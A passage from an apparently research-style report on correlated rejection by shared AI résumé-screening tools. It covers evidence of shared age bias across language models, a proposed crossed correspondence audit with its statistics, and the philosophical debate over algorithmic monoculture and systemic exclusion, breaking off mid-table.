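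They may instead have calculated what share of one model's mistakes the other also made. If so, leading models from three companies share most of their mistakes when forced to choose. That would be the most direct evidence so far of shared error in résumé screening, but the result is only suggestive because the measure isn't clearly defined.

### The same candidate with a different graduation year

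The clearest evidence that models share a mistake about job applicants concerns age. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten models from ten developers, including Google, Nvidia, IBM, Alibaba and Mistral. Anyone can download these models, which have 14 to 35 billion parameters and so are smaller than the leading commercial ones. They tested each model before and after post-training.

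Each prompt described a job and two candidates, and the model chose one to interview. The researchers generated the jobs and candidates from statistics on real vacancies and online career profiles in 76 occupations, most of which require a bachelor's degree. They wrote ten prompts for each occupation and made eight versions of one of the two candidates in each prompt. The versions differed only in the name, which signaled race and sex, and the graduation year, which signaled an age under 35 or over 45. Each model judged each version 20 times, with the order of the candidates reversed in half of the trials, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model (76 × 10 × 8 × 20).

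They adapt Kim and colleagues' definition of exclusion, counting a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models choose them less than half the time. This measure differs from the top-quarter rule, so the two studies' percentages are not comparable.

Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model independently had an even chance of preferring either candidate, about 1% (11/1,024) would be excluded, and if all ten models were identical, about half would be. Most of the 17.3% comes from shared judgement. After post-training, the models relied more on how well a candidate's job title, degree and skills matched the vacancy, and agreed more about which candidate was better. The average correlation between two models' overall preferences rose by 0.377, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.092.

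Differences in suitability can't explain the differences between groups, because the eight versions of a candidate had the same job title, degree, school and skills. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% for the least excluded group to 21.7% for the most excluded. It averaged 14.5% for the younger versions and 20.1% for the older ones, which differed only in graduation year. That gap is a shared error if graduation year should not count against a candidate.

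Post-training reduced older candidates' chances by 3.6 percentage points on average and lowered them in eight of the ten models. The shifts for race and sex were small, and two models accounted for most of the shift for race. The post-trained models tended to favour Black and female candidates, much as the newer models did in the audit by Gao and colleagues. The prompts contained short lists of facts rather than full résumés, so employers' actual tools might treat age differently.

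### What prompts, fine-tuning, cutoffs and sampling change

Employers that use the same model can still set it up differently, but rewording the instructions seems to add little variety. Kim and colleagues found that a model's scores under a brief prompt and a much longer one with a grading scale were strongly correlated. Wording can change how decisive a model is, though. When Castleman and colleagues rephrased their prompt by hand, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, chose correctly 69% of the time instead of 96%, largely because it declined to choose more often. Neither team tested the more realistic case in which each employer writes its own criteria.

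Further training can raise or lower the correlation. In the 2022 experiments, fine-tuning the whole model gave more varied failures than probing. Bone and colleagues found that post-training made models from ten companies more alike. Both findings could hold if the effect depends on what the models are trained to do, since developers want similar behaviour and often use the same public datasets. Bone and colleagues also compared intermediate versions of one model, Olmo, and traced most of the added age bias to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. The same stage brought the largest improvement in choosing candidates by their qualifications. They suggest that companies create their own training examples instead of using common public ones, but they did not test whether this would help.

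The correlation between two employers' decisions depends on their cutoffs as well as on the underlying scores. Suppose two employers use different vendors, whose scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5. If both employers pass the top half of applicants, their decisions have a correlation of 0.33. The correlation falls to 0.31 if they pass the top quarter, and to 0.20 if they pass only the top 5%. Stricter cutoffs therefore lower the correlation between decisions, even though they leave more people rejected by both employers. A study of two lenient employers and a study of two strict ones could report quite different correlations for the same pair of models.

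Random sampling can have the largest effect on whether employers reject the same people. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its operator can either always take the likeliest answer or have the model draw one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose ten employers use an identical model that gives an applicant a 30% chance of an interview. If they all take the likeliest answer, all ten reject her. If they each sample independently, the chance of ten rejections is only 2.8% (0.7¹⁰). But sampling would also reject an applicant with a 70% chance at three in ten employers on average, and it would barely help an applicant whose chance is close to zero.

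The 17.3% figure describes employers that always take a model's most likely answer. Under the definition used by Bone and colleagues, a candidate whom all ten models choose 45% of the time counts as excluded. If ten employers each sampled one answer, all of them would reject that candidate only about 0.3% of the time.

### Several models from one dataset

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, treat the problem mathematically and report no experiments. They study how rarely several employers' models can all be wrong about the same person when the models learn from a single dataset. If each employer had its own independent data and each model had a probability q of being wrong about an applicant, all k models would be wrong with probability qᵏ, which is one in a thousand for three employers and q = 0.1. They try to get close to this probability with only one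 dataset.

Whether separately built models wrongly reject the same applicant depends on where their mistakes come from. Many training methods make random choices, such as the model's starting values, and a number called a seed determines those choices. Some mistakes depend mostly on the seed, so a model trained on the same data with a different seed would probably get the applicant right. Other mistakes come from the data. If the dataset includes no one like the applicant, every run will tend to make the same mistake.

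Cohen and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case in which the seed matters most. Their condition is that a method run with the same seed on two different samples of data gives the same prediction about any particular person, except with a small probability ρ. If q is below one half, then for most datasets k runs with fresh seeds are all wrong with probability at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

"Most" here means a share of at least 1 − √ρ. With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and three employers, the bound is 0.3³, or 2.7%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. The bound is much weaker than the 0.1% that separate data would give, but it still shrinks quickly as employers are added.

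Changing the random seed doesn't help when the training data lack the necessary information. Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual background, such as training in a military trade. A dataset of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, and all the models trained on it may then reject the group's members. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 people and to 0.7% with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable probability that every model fails.

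In practice, the researchers recommend splitting the data, because methods that meet their condition on seeds need a great deal of data. Two models trained on separate halves are each somewhat less accurate than one trained on all the data, but they can both be wrong about the same applicant less often than a single model used by both employers. The proof assumes that some rule the models can learn gets every case right. Hiring records probably don't meet this assumption, since people with identical résumés can turn out very differently.

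Splitting the data does not help if the models start from the same flawed foundation model. Suppose one foundation model in ten fails to recognize the value of a certain foreign diploma, and the other nine assess it correctly. Each employer then has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant with that diploma. If ten employers choose their foundation models independently, the chance that all ten reject her is one in ten billion. If they all use the same one, it is 10%. Cohen and colleagues show that, in general, variation in quality between foundation models can only raise the probability of a joint failure when employers share one. Rerunning the fine-tuning cannot generally fix such a flaw.

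## Designing an audit that can detect correlated rejection

Experiments on models show that tools from different developers often fail the same people, but these experiments leave out employers, who set the cutoffs and decide whom to call. Vendor records show what deployed tools decided, but not which of the rejected applicants were suitable. A correspondence audit could address both problems, because researchers write the applications and real employers answer them. Existing audits can't, because they give each fictitious applicant a largely new résumé at every firm. Researchers would instead need to send one unchanged résumé to many employers, some of which share a screening tool. The design and calculations below were developed for this report and don't come from a published study, though many practical details come from Kline and colleagues.

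### Who receives which application

Researchers write 500 fictitious profiles for one kind of entry-level work, such as customer service, and choose 100 large employers that recruit for it. Fifty of these employers (the sharing group) use the same screening tool. The other fifty (the comparison group) do not use it and, as far as possible, do not share any other tool. The researchers send each profile to eight employers in each group, for a total of 8,000 applications.

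The employers that share a tool and the comparison employers should be as alike as possible in everything else, especially industry. Kline and colleagues found that industry explained 58% of the variation between firms in their racial callback gaps. If most employers sharing the tool were retailers and most comparison employers were banks, habits common to retailers would look like an effect of the tool.

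A fixed profile can't plausibly apply nationwide, because its address and schooling are in one place. The researchers could therefore pick five metropolitan areas and write 100 profiles for each. If every employer contributes two vacancies per area and every vacancy receives eight profiles, each group of 50 employers gets 4,000 applications (50 × 10 × 8). Two profiles should rarely share more than one vacancy. If the same eight always went to the same vacancies, the researchers could not separate employers' agreement about one of them from their agreement about the other seven.

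The auditor then uses coin tosses to set three features of each profile that are unrelated to merit: whether the résumé has one column or two, which of two sets of phrases describes the same duties, and whether the name is distinctively Black or white. Each profile keeps these features at all sixteen employers.

Who writes the résumés also matters. Yashwant and colleagues warn that a model may favour text written by its own family of models, and recommend using different families to write and score the résumés. Auditors of real employers usually don't know which model will score the résumés, so they could write them by hand, or use several models and record which one wrote each profile as a fourth feature.

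### The estimators

Let y be 1 if the employer tries to contact the applicant within 30 days and 0 if it does not. For profile i at vacancy j, subtract the average reply to the other seven profiles there:

dᵢⱼ = yᵢⱼ − (average of y for the other seven profiles at vacancy j)

Suppose an employer calls back two of the eight profiles sent to its vacancy. Those two each get d = 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, and the other six each get d = 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. If two such employers both call the same profile back, the product of its two d values is 0.73. If neither calls, the product is 0.08, and if only one does, it is −0.24. When the employers decide independently, these products average to zero.

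Subtracting the vacancy's own rate matters because callback rates change with the season and the economy. In the data of Kline and colleagues, callback rates fell between October 2019 and February 2020, as seasonal hiring ended, and were much higher in the final wave. A profile sent in a good month would do well with every employer, and without the subtraction this would look like agreement among employers about the applicant.

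Each group's correlation is then

r = C / V

where C is the average of dᵢⱼ × dᵢₖ over all profiles and all pairs of employers in the group that received the same profile, and V is the average variance of the replies within a vacancy. The main result is the difference:

Δ = r(sharing group) − r(comparison group)

The comparison group's correlation reflects agreement that employers would show without a common tool, such as a preference for better-written résumés or a prejudice about a name. Both groups receive the same 500 profiles, so this agreement should appear in both correlations and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

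Jo and colleagues argue that every measure of excess agreement depends on the analyst's baseline. That problem is smaller in this audit because the researchers don't have to infer an applicant's quality from the rejections. They still have to choose which employers to compare, so they should report Δ for several reasonable choices.

### What 8,000 applications can detect

Eight employers form 28 pairs, so 500 profiles give 14,000 pairs in each group. If there is no correlation, the standard error is about 1/√14,000 = 0.0085 for each group's r and 0.012 for the difference between the groups. Each vacancy's callback rate is estimated from only seven other profiles, which raises the standard error of the difference to 0.014.

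The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of employers per profile, so the same 8,000 applications can give quite different precision.

| Profiles | Employers per profile in each group | Pairs in each group | Standard error of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 6,000 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 8 | 14,000 | 0.014 |
| 250 | 16 | 30,000 | 0.009 |

Using fewer profiles makes the result depend more on the peculiarities of a few hundred invented people, and each of them appears more often on the same platform. Lost applications also remove more usable data than they would in an ordinary audit, because a pair counts only if both applications arrive. Some of the vacancies that Kline and colleagues sampled closed early, and only 87% received all eight applications. If one application in ten fails to arrive, the study loses about 19% of its pairs.

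To test whether a group's correlation could be due to chance, researchers can shuffle the profile labels within each vacancy thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data give a correlation at least as large. For Δ, they can get a confidence interval by resampling whole profiles, much as Gao and colleagues resampled whole job postings 2,000 times.

A variant would compare two tools by sending each profile to eight employers that use tool A and eight that use tool B. The researchers would then compare pairs on the same tool with pairs on different tools. The same 8,000 applications would give 28,000 same-tool pairs and 32,000 different-tool pairs, with a standard error of about 0.009. Applicants could also use the results to judge whether, after a rejection through one vendor's tool, they have a better chance with employers that use the other.

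### Testing for a shared error

A positive Δ does not prove that the tool makes mistakes, because the 500 profiles may differ in some relevant way that the tool detects and the researchers overlooked. The coin-toss features remove this doubt, because a two-column résumé doesn't make an applicant worse at customer service. If two-column résumés get fewer callbacks from the sharing employers but not from the comparison employers, and the two groups are otherwise alike, the tool is the likely cause and the rejections are shared errors.

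For each feature, the researchers compare the callback rates of profiles with and without it. With 2,000 applications of each kind, a group's estimate of the difference has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, or 1.6 in the sharing group, where results for the same profile are correlated. The gap between the two groups' estimates has a standard error of about two points, so the study would reliably detect a gap of about six. This is a demanding threshold because, if recruiters call back 40% of the people the tool passes, the feature would have to cut the tool's pass rate by about 15 points to lower the callback rate by six points.

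The size of a penalty also shows how much of Δ it explains. If the two-column layout lowers the callback rate by 12 points and half of the profiles have it, the layout alone produces a correlation of about 0.02 (0.12² / 4, divided by a variance of 0.178). If Δ is 0.05, the tool must also be reacting consistently to something else.

A few employers could account for an average penalty measured across fifty. Eighty applications per employer are too few to check this, since the standard error for one employer's penalty is more than nine points. A follow-up could test only the feature with the largest penalty and send about 300 applications to each employer, enough to detect a 12-point penalty four times out of five. Twenty employers would require about 6,000 applications, which is well within the range of a single study, since Kline and colleagues aimed for 1,000 per firm.

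Some features will seem to matter by chance, so researchers should also name the features and tests in advance, as Kline and colleagues did in a registered plan.

### Assumptions behind the comparison

The most important assumption is that, without the tool, employers in the two groups would agree about these profiles to the same extent. Matching by industry and job helps, but employers chose their vendors, and firms that buy the same tool may also judge applicants similarly. The feature test is less exposed to this problem, but it could still go wrong if the firms that bought the tool also happened to employ recruiters who dislike two-column résumés.

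A better test would follow employers that start or stop using the tool. If fifteen firms adopted it between two waves of the audit, and the penalty for two-column résumés appeared only at those firms, differences in employers' taste would be a poor explanation. Researchers can't arrange such changes, so they would have to learn of them in time to audit the firms before and after.

The tool must also stay the same while the audit runs. Vendors can replace a model without announcing it, so two employers that received the same profile three months apart may have used different versions. Sending each profile to all sixteen employers within a week or two would limit this problem.

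Finally, the calculations assume that an employer judges each of the eight profiles without regard to the others. A recruiter with two interview slots may call back two and ignore a third that is just as good. This competition would add noise to the replies. Two very similar profiles could also make the recruiter suspicious.

### How the signal fades

The pymetrics models passed about 58% of applicants, and their decisions had a correlation of roughly 0.23 by the earlier estimate. An audit would observe callbacks instead of those decisions. Suppose a recruiter at each employer calls back 40% of the people the tool passes, independently of the other employers. The callback rate is then 0.58 × 0.40 = 23%, close to the rate in the Kline data. If s is the tool's pass rate, q the recruiter's callback rate and ρ the correlation between the tools' decisions, the correlation between callbacks is

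ρ × q × (1 − s) / (1 − s × q) = 0.23 × 0.40 × 0.42 / 0.768 = 0.050

More than three quarters of the correlation in the tool's decisions disappears in callbacks, because recruiters' separate choices add variation unrelated to the tool. Even if every sharing employer used one identical model with the same cutoff (ρ = 1), callbacks would have a correlation of only 0.22. The loss is smaller if recruiters rely on the score when choosing among the people who passed, or if the tool is strict. If the tool passes only 25% of applicants, a third of the correlation remains in callbacks, compared with about a fifth if it passes 58%.

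The study described above would still detect a Δ of 0.05 about nine times out of ten. The standard error of Δ rises to about 0.016 when the sharing group's results are correlated, but 0.05 is more than three times that.

Uncertainty about which employers use the tool weakens the audit more. Suppose the researchers put fifty of a vendor's customers in the sharing group, but only 18% of the vendor's customers have switched the feature on. The chance that both employers in a pair use it is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3%. The average correlation falls to 0.0016, and a study would need more than four million applications to detect it reliably.

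| What the researchers observe in the sharing group | Correlation | Chance that 8,000 applications detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own decisions | 0.23 | nearly certain |
| Callbacks, if every employer uses the tool | 0.050 | about 90% |
| Callbacks, if 80% of employers use it | 0.032 | just under 60% |
| Callbacks, if 18% of employers use it | 0.0016 | about 5%, the false-alarm rate |

A study of a vendor's customers in general would almost certainly find no correlated rejection, even if the tool's decisions were strongly correlated wherever employers used it.

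Researchers may be able to recover some of the lost signal from the timing of rejections. A rejection that arrives at three in the morning, four minutes after the application, almost certainly came from software. If timing revealed all the tool's decisions, about 50 profiles and 800 applications would be enough. But many employers never send rejections, and others may delay automatic ones.

### Finding out who uses the tool

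The tracking system behind a careers page is fairly easy to identify. Maurer (2019) reports that the software company Ongig identified the systems of 476 of the Fortune 500 by studying their careers sites, much as Jobscan did later. Learning how much an employer relies on its system is harder. In a survey of 1,725 people reported in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 12.1% said that tracking systems were used for all screening tasks in their hiring, 24.0% said "occasionally," and 20.3% said not at all.

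Even litigants have trouble establishing who was scored. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination case against Workday. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argued in November 2026 that there was no evidence its AI had scored them. It also said that the three features in dispute were built by two companies and trained on different data. Two employers can therefore both use "Workday's AI" without using the same model.

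Researchers who can access the tool can identify which employers use it by running the profiles through it and comparing the results with each employer's callbacks. For an employer that uses the same model and cutoff, the correlation between the tool's decisions and the employer's callbacks would be about 0.47 under the assumptions above. The correlation between two such employers' callbacks is only 0.22 because two recruiters add noise instead of one. With 80 applications, the standard error is about 0.11, which is small enough to recognise such an employer. If an employer's model had a correlation of only 0.23 with the tested one, its callbacks would have a correlation of about 0.11 with the tool's decisions, which 80 applications could not distinguish from zero.

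However, vendors have little reason to sell access to researchers who want to test their products, and the same product may work differently when an employer sets its own criteria. The result would also identify only employers that configured the tool much as the researchers did.

The comparison group can also be contaminated. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) points out that job platforms such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter use machine learning to recommend applicants, so algorithms help screen applicants even for organisations that never chose to use one. If many of the comparison employers recruit through one platform, they share a tool without knowing it. Kline and colleagues applied through companies' own websites, which avoids most of this problem.

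### Duplicates, identity checks and games

To avoid detection, Kline and colleagues never reused an e-mail address or phone number within a firm, and they usually left a day or two between the pairs of applications sent to one vacancy. The crossed design can follow the same rules within each firm. Their lists gave about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, which is enough for the crossed design.

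The crossed design must, however, reuse each identity across firms. One person applying to sixteen employers is ordinary, but a vendor that hosts many of the fifty sharing employers might notice 500 new applicants from the same five cities with similar résumés and recently created e-mail accounts. If it flagged them as fakes, every sharing employer would reject them, and the researchers would mistake fraud detection for shared error. They should check that the profiles' overall callback rate is plausible in both groups, though a flag on only some profiles would be harder to spot.

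Application sites have also become harder to use at scale. Only 72 of the 108 firms were in all five waves of the Kline experiment, partly because of the pandemic and partly because of new barriers on the sites. Sites that text a code to the applicant's phone add little expense, but sites that require an identity document rule out fictitious applicants, because forging a document is a crime.

Games and video interviews are the hardest obstacle, and they are where a vendor's scoring matters most. Prepared answers can get a fictitious applicant through a questionnaire, but a real person has to play a game, and the result reflects that person's own reactions. Researchers could hire players, but they would lose the main advantage of a correspondence study over an audit with actors. *Audits as Evidence* (2019) explains that written applications let researchers vary one perceived trait while holding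 the others fixed. Researchers cannot vary a player's reaction time in this way.

An audit can still randomize a few features of a game session, such as whether the person plays on a phone or a laptop. If phone players failed at every client of one vendor, that would be a shared error. The audit would need hundreds of paid players, and it could test each one only once during the months that the vendor keeps their results.

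### Deception, employers' time and terms of use

Correspondence audits deceive employers without their consent, and Bommasani and colleagues note that critics have objected to this. The usual defence is that announcing the test would change employers' behaviour, and that each employer loses little. If recruiters spent a minute on each of the 8,000 applications, they would spend about 133 hours in total, or 80 minutes per employer. The researchers should quickly decline the expected callbacks, about 1,900 in all, so that real applicants get the interviews. This burden is small for a company that receives thousands of applications per vacancy, but it would be harder to justify at a small charity.

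Ethics boards have allowed such studies. The boards at Auburn University and the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse ruled that the experiment by Braun and colleagues was not human-subjects research, and the researchers agreed to keep the audited organisations anonymous. Anonymity makes a study of shared tools less useful, since applicants and regulators would want to know which tool was at fault. A reasonable compromise is to name the vendor but not its customers, although this might reveal who they are if the vendor has few of them.

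The legal position is less settled. Application forms commonly ask people to certify that their answers are true, and websites often forbid automated submissions. Kline and colleagues used their own software to submit most of their applications from the second wave onward. They note that it is unresolved whether organisations that gather evidence by testing have legal standing, so testers might be unable to sue on their own behalf even with a strong finding.

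Employers could remove most of these problems by agreeing to receive test profiles at unannounced times. If they also shared the tool's scores, researchers would not have to infer its decisions from callbacks. But employers who suspect a problem may be the least willing to take part.

### What other data can and cannot identify

An audit is only one way to study correlated rejection. The alternatives have different blind spots.

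| Source | Can identify | Cannot identify |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed audit | Whether an irrelevant feature costs callbacks at employers sharing a tool | How many real applicants the error affects |
| Vendor records | How often one vendor's models reject the same real people | Whether those people were suitable, or how rival vendors judged them |
| Direct queries to models | Whether several models make the same mistake about a known profile | Which model, instructions and cutoff an employer uses |
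| Pooled records from applicants | How often real people fail across all vendors | Suitability, and usually the tool behind each rejection |
| Regulators' routine data | Who works at large companies, and how long people search for jobs | Any one applicant's results at several employers |

**Vendor records** are the only source here that shows a deployed tool's decisions about large numbers of real people, but researchers can get them only if the vendor is willing to provide them. Either side could end the pymetrics agreement with thirty days' notice. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings may discourage other companies from sharing data.

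A cooperative vendor could run the feature test without sending fictitious applications to employers. It could change the layout of stored résumés, rerun all its clients' models and count the real applicants who had failed because of a two-column layout. Nobody outside the company could do this as completely, because only the vendor has both the résumés and every client's settings.

**Direct queries** cost little and deceive nobody. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) proposed sending matched applications to language models to meet existing audit requirements. *Computer says 'no'* (2023), an audit of ChatGPT, notes that researchers can also submit similar profiles one after another without worrying that one judgement will affect the next. But the researcher has to invent the prompt, and an employer's real criteria may matter more than the model.

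**Pooled records** would consist of application results that job seekers agree to share. They would cover games and interviews, involve no deception and include every vendor a person encountered. The difficulty is that few pairs of employers would share a tool. Suppose 2,000 volunteers each report ten applications, which gives 90,000 pairs of employers. If 40% of the employers use one vendor's system and 18% of those have switched the feature on, both employers use the feature in only about 470 pairs. The standard error of their correlation would be about 0.046, nearly as large as the expected signal of 0.05.

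US regulators collect yearly reports on workforce make-up from companies with at least 100 employees. Bommasani and colleagues explain that these reports are aggregated and anonymised, so nobody can link one person's results across employers. They suggest watching the length of job searches in the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, but many things besides software affect how long people look for work. An agency could detect correlated rejection much better if it used its investigative powers to obtain a vendor's database, which would give it the same kind of records as the pymetrics study without needing the vendor's consent.

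The sources work best in sequence. Researchers could try several hundred irrelevant features on a dozen language models in an afternoon and keep the few that most of the models penalise. They would then test only those on real employers, where each application is expensive. This is a better use of 8,000 applications than guessing, though the chosen features may still not matter in practice.

Part of the employer stage may be possible without sending new applications. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the Kline experiment by the research network that helped fund it, links to the public data. Nine companies each hosted the application sites of two or more of the firms, and the researchers drew résumé layouts at random from a database. If the files record each application's layout, anyone could check whether the same layouts did badly at firms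 with the same host. A positive result would be informative, but a null result would mean little because the company that hosts a firm's application site may not be the one that scores its applicants.

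## Whether correlated rejection leaves more people without work

A crossed audit could show that fifty employers reject the same suitable applicant because their common tool misreads her résumé. This makes it harder for her to find work, but each employer that rejects her still has a vacancy and will probably fill it with someone else. So shared tools might put more people out of work, or only change who is out of work. Writers on this question have relied mostly on philosophical argument and simplified mathematical models of hiring, because almost nobody has data on it.

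### The argument from systemic exclusion

Critics of monoculture warn of systemic exclusion, in which repeated rejections shut a person out of work or out of a whole class of jobs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Employers that share a screening tool reject the same people.
2. People whom every employer screens out stay out of work.
3. If employers used different tools, fewer people would be in that position.
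4. The arrangement therefore wrongs the people it shuts out.

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman (2022). They begin with a single employer, and argue that a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces has a poor way to find staff but wrongs nobody. They think a decision is arbitrary, in the most plausible sense, when it doesn't serve the employer's own aims, and employers have no duty to applicants to pursue those aims efficiently. An employer that breaks a promise about its criteria, or rejects people for their race, does wrong them, but for reasons other than arbitrariness.

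Rejection by a model is more serious when many employers rely on it. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a model's training data all happened to be bad employees, and the model learned to reject anyone from Williams. A Williams graduate loses one possible job if one firm uses the model, but most of her prospects if most firms in her field use it or use different models trained on the same records. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion this broad needs a justification. An arbitrary tool has none, since it doesn't help the employers. An accurate tool does help them, but their interests may not be enough to justify severe exclusion. Passing an ordinary fairness check doesn't answer this objection, because such checks compare groups rather than individuals.

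Creel and Hellman note that several moral theories would object to broad exclusion, but they leave a full defence of the claim that it is wrong for another work. Creel later proposed basing that claim on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject it. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe this argument, from an unpublished manuscript by Creel, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. People whom a shared tool shuts out could reasonably reject it if a cheap and feasible alternative would reduce the exclusion without merely moving it to others. Creel prefers that each firm add some randomness to its own screening. In this version of the argument, an applicant has had a chance at a job only if the algorithm's score guarantees that a human will consider the application.

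### The reply that the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan reject the third premise. They imagine firms that hire one after another, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If all the firms use the same ranking, the runner-up at the first firm is the top choice at the second. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people end up without work whether the firms use the same ranking or ninety different ones.

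Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share a ranking, C is left without a job only when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings (A, B, C and B, A, C).

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. Firm 1 hires A in two of its six rankings, and Firm 2 then prefers B to C in three of its six, so C gets no job in 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. In another six pairs, Firm 1 hires B and Firm 2 prefers A to C. C therefore gets no job in 12 of the 36 pairs, or one third, the same as before.

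| | One shared ranking | Two separate rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cases | 6 | 36 |
| Both firms rank C last | 2 (33%) | 4 (11%) |
| C gets no job | 2 (33%) | 12 (33%) |

The middle row, which I added to their example, shows that separate rankings make it a third as likely that both firms rank C last. This makes the exclusion argument tempting, but C can also end up without a job by coming second on both lists, if Firm 1 prefers A and Firm 2 prefers B.

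Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, reach the same conclusion for large markets in which applicants also choose between firms. Each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above its cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. The cutoffs settle at the level that fills every job. Peng and Garg prove that this level is lower when firms share a tool, because the firms make offers to the same people, who decline most of them.

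In the earlier comparison, each of the ten employers rejected 75% of applicants, and far more applicants were rejected everywhere with one identical model than with independent decisions. Suppose instead that the ten employers together have jobs for a quarter of the applicants. With independent tools, each employer would have to raise its rejection rate to 97.2%. Three quarters of the applicants would then be rejected everywhere (0.972^10 ≈ 0.75), the same share as with one identical model.

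Creel could answer that a person's chance of being considered by a human matters, whatever happens to employment. Hedden and Raghavan compare that view to saying that a sports team that missed the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They concede that getting past the software can help someone who doesn't get the job, since an interview is good practice and helps with confidence. But an applicant who passes the screen and never hears about it gains very little.

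### Groups, chances and repeated years

Even if the same number of people go without work, a shared tool might concentrate the loss in one social group. Suppose ten of the 100 candidates for 90 jobs belong to a minority. Hedden and Raghavan show that if every ranking is equally likely, the chance that all ten miss out is about one in 17 trillion, whether the employers share one ranking or use ninety. With one ranking, all ten miss out only if they fill the bottom ten places. It would be the same mistake as with candidate C to think that, with ninety rankings, they miss out only if they come last on every one, which would be far less likely.

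Under other assumptions, a shared tool and a mixture of tools have different effects. If every available tool ranks some group below everyone else, a shared tool will exclude one group entirely, while a mixture may not. If no tool is that extreme, a shared tool can't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think one case is more realistic than the other. They add that investigators could detect discrimination more easily with a shared tool, because one ranking determines the outcomes.

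Total exclusion is an odd test, though. The models that Bone and colleagues studied passed over older candidates somewhat more often than younger ones, and a bias of that size leaves more of a group jobless without reducing its chances of being hired to zero.

Another version of the objection is that one fixed ranking makes each candidate certain to get a job or certain not to, whereas a mixture of tools seems to give most people a chance somewhere in between. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single tool can behave randomly, and that several tools with fixed rankings give nobody an in-between chance once the order of hiring is settled. They also question why in-between chances would be fairer. The philosopher John Broome argued that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, but job candidates differ in merit. Even if their chances ought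 to match their merit, certainty can come closer to that ideal than a lottery. If two candidates should have chances of 90% and 10%, hiring the first comes closer than tossing a coin.

With chances of 55% and 45%, the coin toss is much closer. In a large pool, the applicants just above and below a cutoff will usually be about that similar, so the reply is weakest for those near it, whom a small change in the model would affect most.

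The last version concerns repeated years. If everyone reapplies annually and the shared ranking never changes, the same people miss out every time. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent tool would respond to new credentials and recent work. They also show that separate tools can be just as rigid. Suppose Firm 1 ranks the candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. Each hires its top candidate, so A and C get jobs. The next year both rankings reverse, but the firms hire A and C again and B misses out twice. Varied tools that judged people very accurately might be the most rigid of all, since accurate judgements don't change much from year to year.

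### Cutoffs, unfilled vacancies and long spells without work

Hedden and Raghavan study a market in which software ranks everyone and firms work down the list until they have hired. They chose this extreme case because they think that if it is fairly harmless, partial reliance on a shared tool probably is too. But unlike a ranking, a screening cutoff determines whom a recruiter looks at, and a recruiter who runs out of acceptable people may not go back to those below the cutoff.

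The answer in the three-candidate example changes if firms behave that way. Suppose each firm interviews only its top-ranked candidate and withdraws the vacancy if that person takes another job. With a shared ranking, both firms try to hire the same person, so one vacancy goes unfilled and two people have no work. With separate rankings, the firms' first choices differ two times out of three, so on average they hire 1.67 people instead of one.

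Hedden and Raghavan concede that more people get jobs under a polyculture if firms hire everyone above a fixed threshold, but they object that such a model assumes extra jobs from the start. They also acknowledge that firms pursuing the same candidates may fail to fill their vacancies, but treat this as a small caveat. Its size depends on how often real employers give up on a search, which their argument can't establish. Peng and Garg likewise assume that firms would rather fill a position than leave it empty. They leave open whether worse hiring would reduce the number of jobs firms offer later.

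Critics can also point to how long people go without work. Suppose ten of every 100 people are jobless each year. If the ten are a new random draw every time, the chance that a given person is jobless three years running is 0.1%. If instead 80% of one year's jobless are also jobless the next, the chance is 6.4% (0.10 × 0.8 × 0.8). The unemployment rate is 10% in both cases, but in the second, about six of every 100 people have been out of work for three years, long enough to lose savings and skills.

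Tools that favour recent experience could make this worse, because someone who found no work last year has none to show. Many of the companies that Fuller and colleagues surveyed discarded résumés with long gaps, so a year without work can lead to another rejection. Separate tools could have the same effect if they all penalise gaps. In the pymetrics simulation, even the least successful applicant passed some of the models, so complete and permanent exclusion by one vendor's models looks rare. A very low pass rate could still keep someone out of work for years.

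### When a better tool leads to worse hiring

So far the argument has been about applicants. Employers have their own reason to worry about monoculture, and the earliest formal work on it concerned them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a common algorithm that ranks them more accurately, and they hire in random order. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both firms may rationally choose the algorithm even though both would hire better people, on average, by relying on their own judgement. (Raghavan is also a co-author of the 2026 defence of monoculture.)

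A numerical example of my own shows how this can happen. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to any firm. A firm's own ranking is correct 50% of the time, the algorithm's is correct 53% of the time, and each is random otherwise.

| Rankings the firms use | Average value of each firm's hire | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 6.35 and 6.35 | 12.71 |
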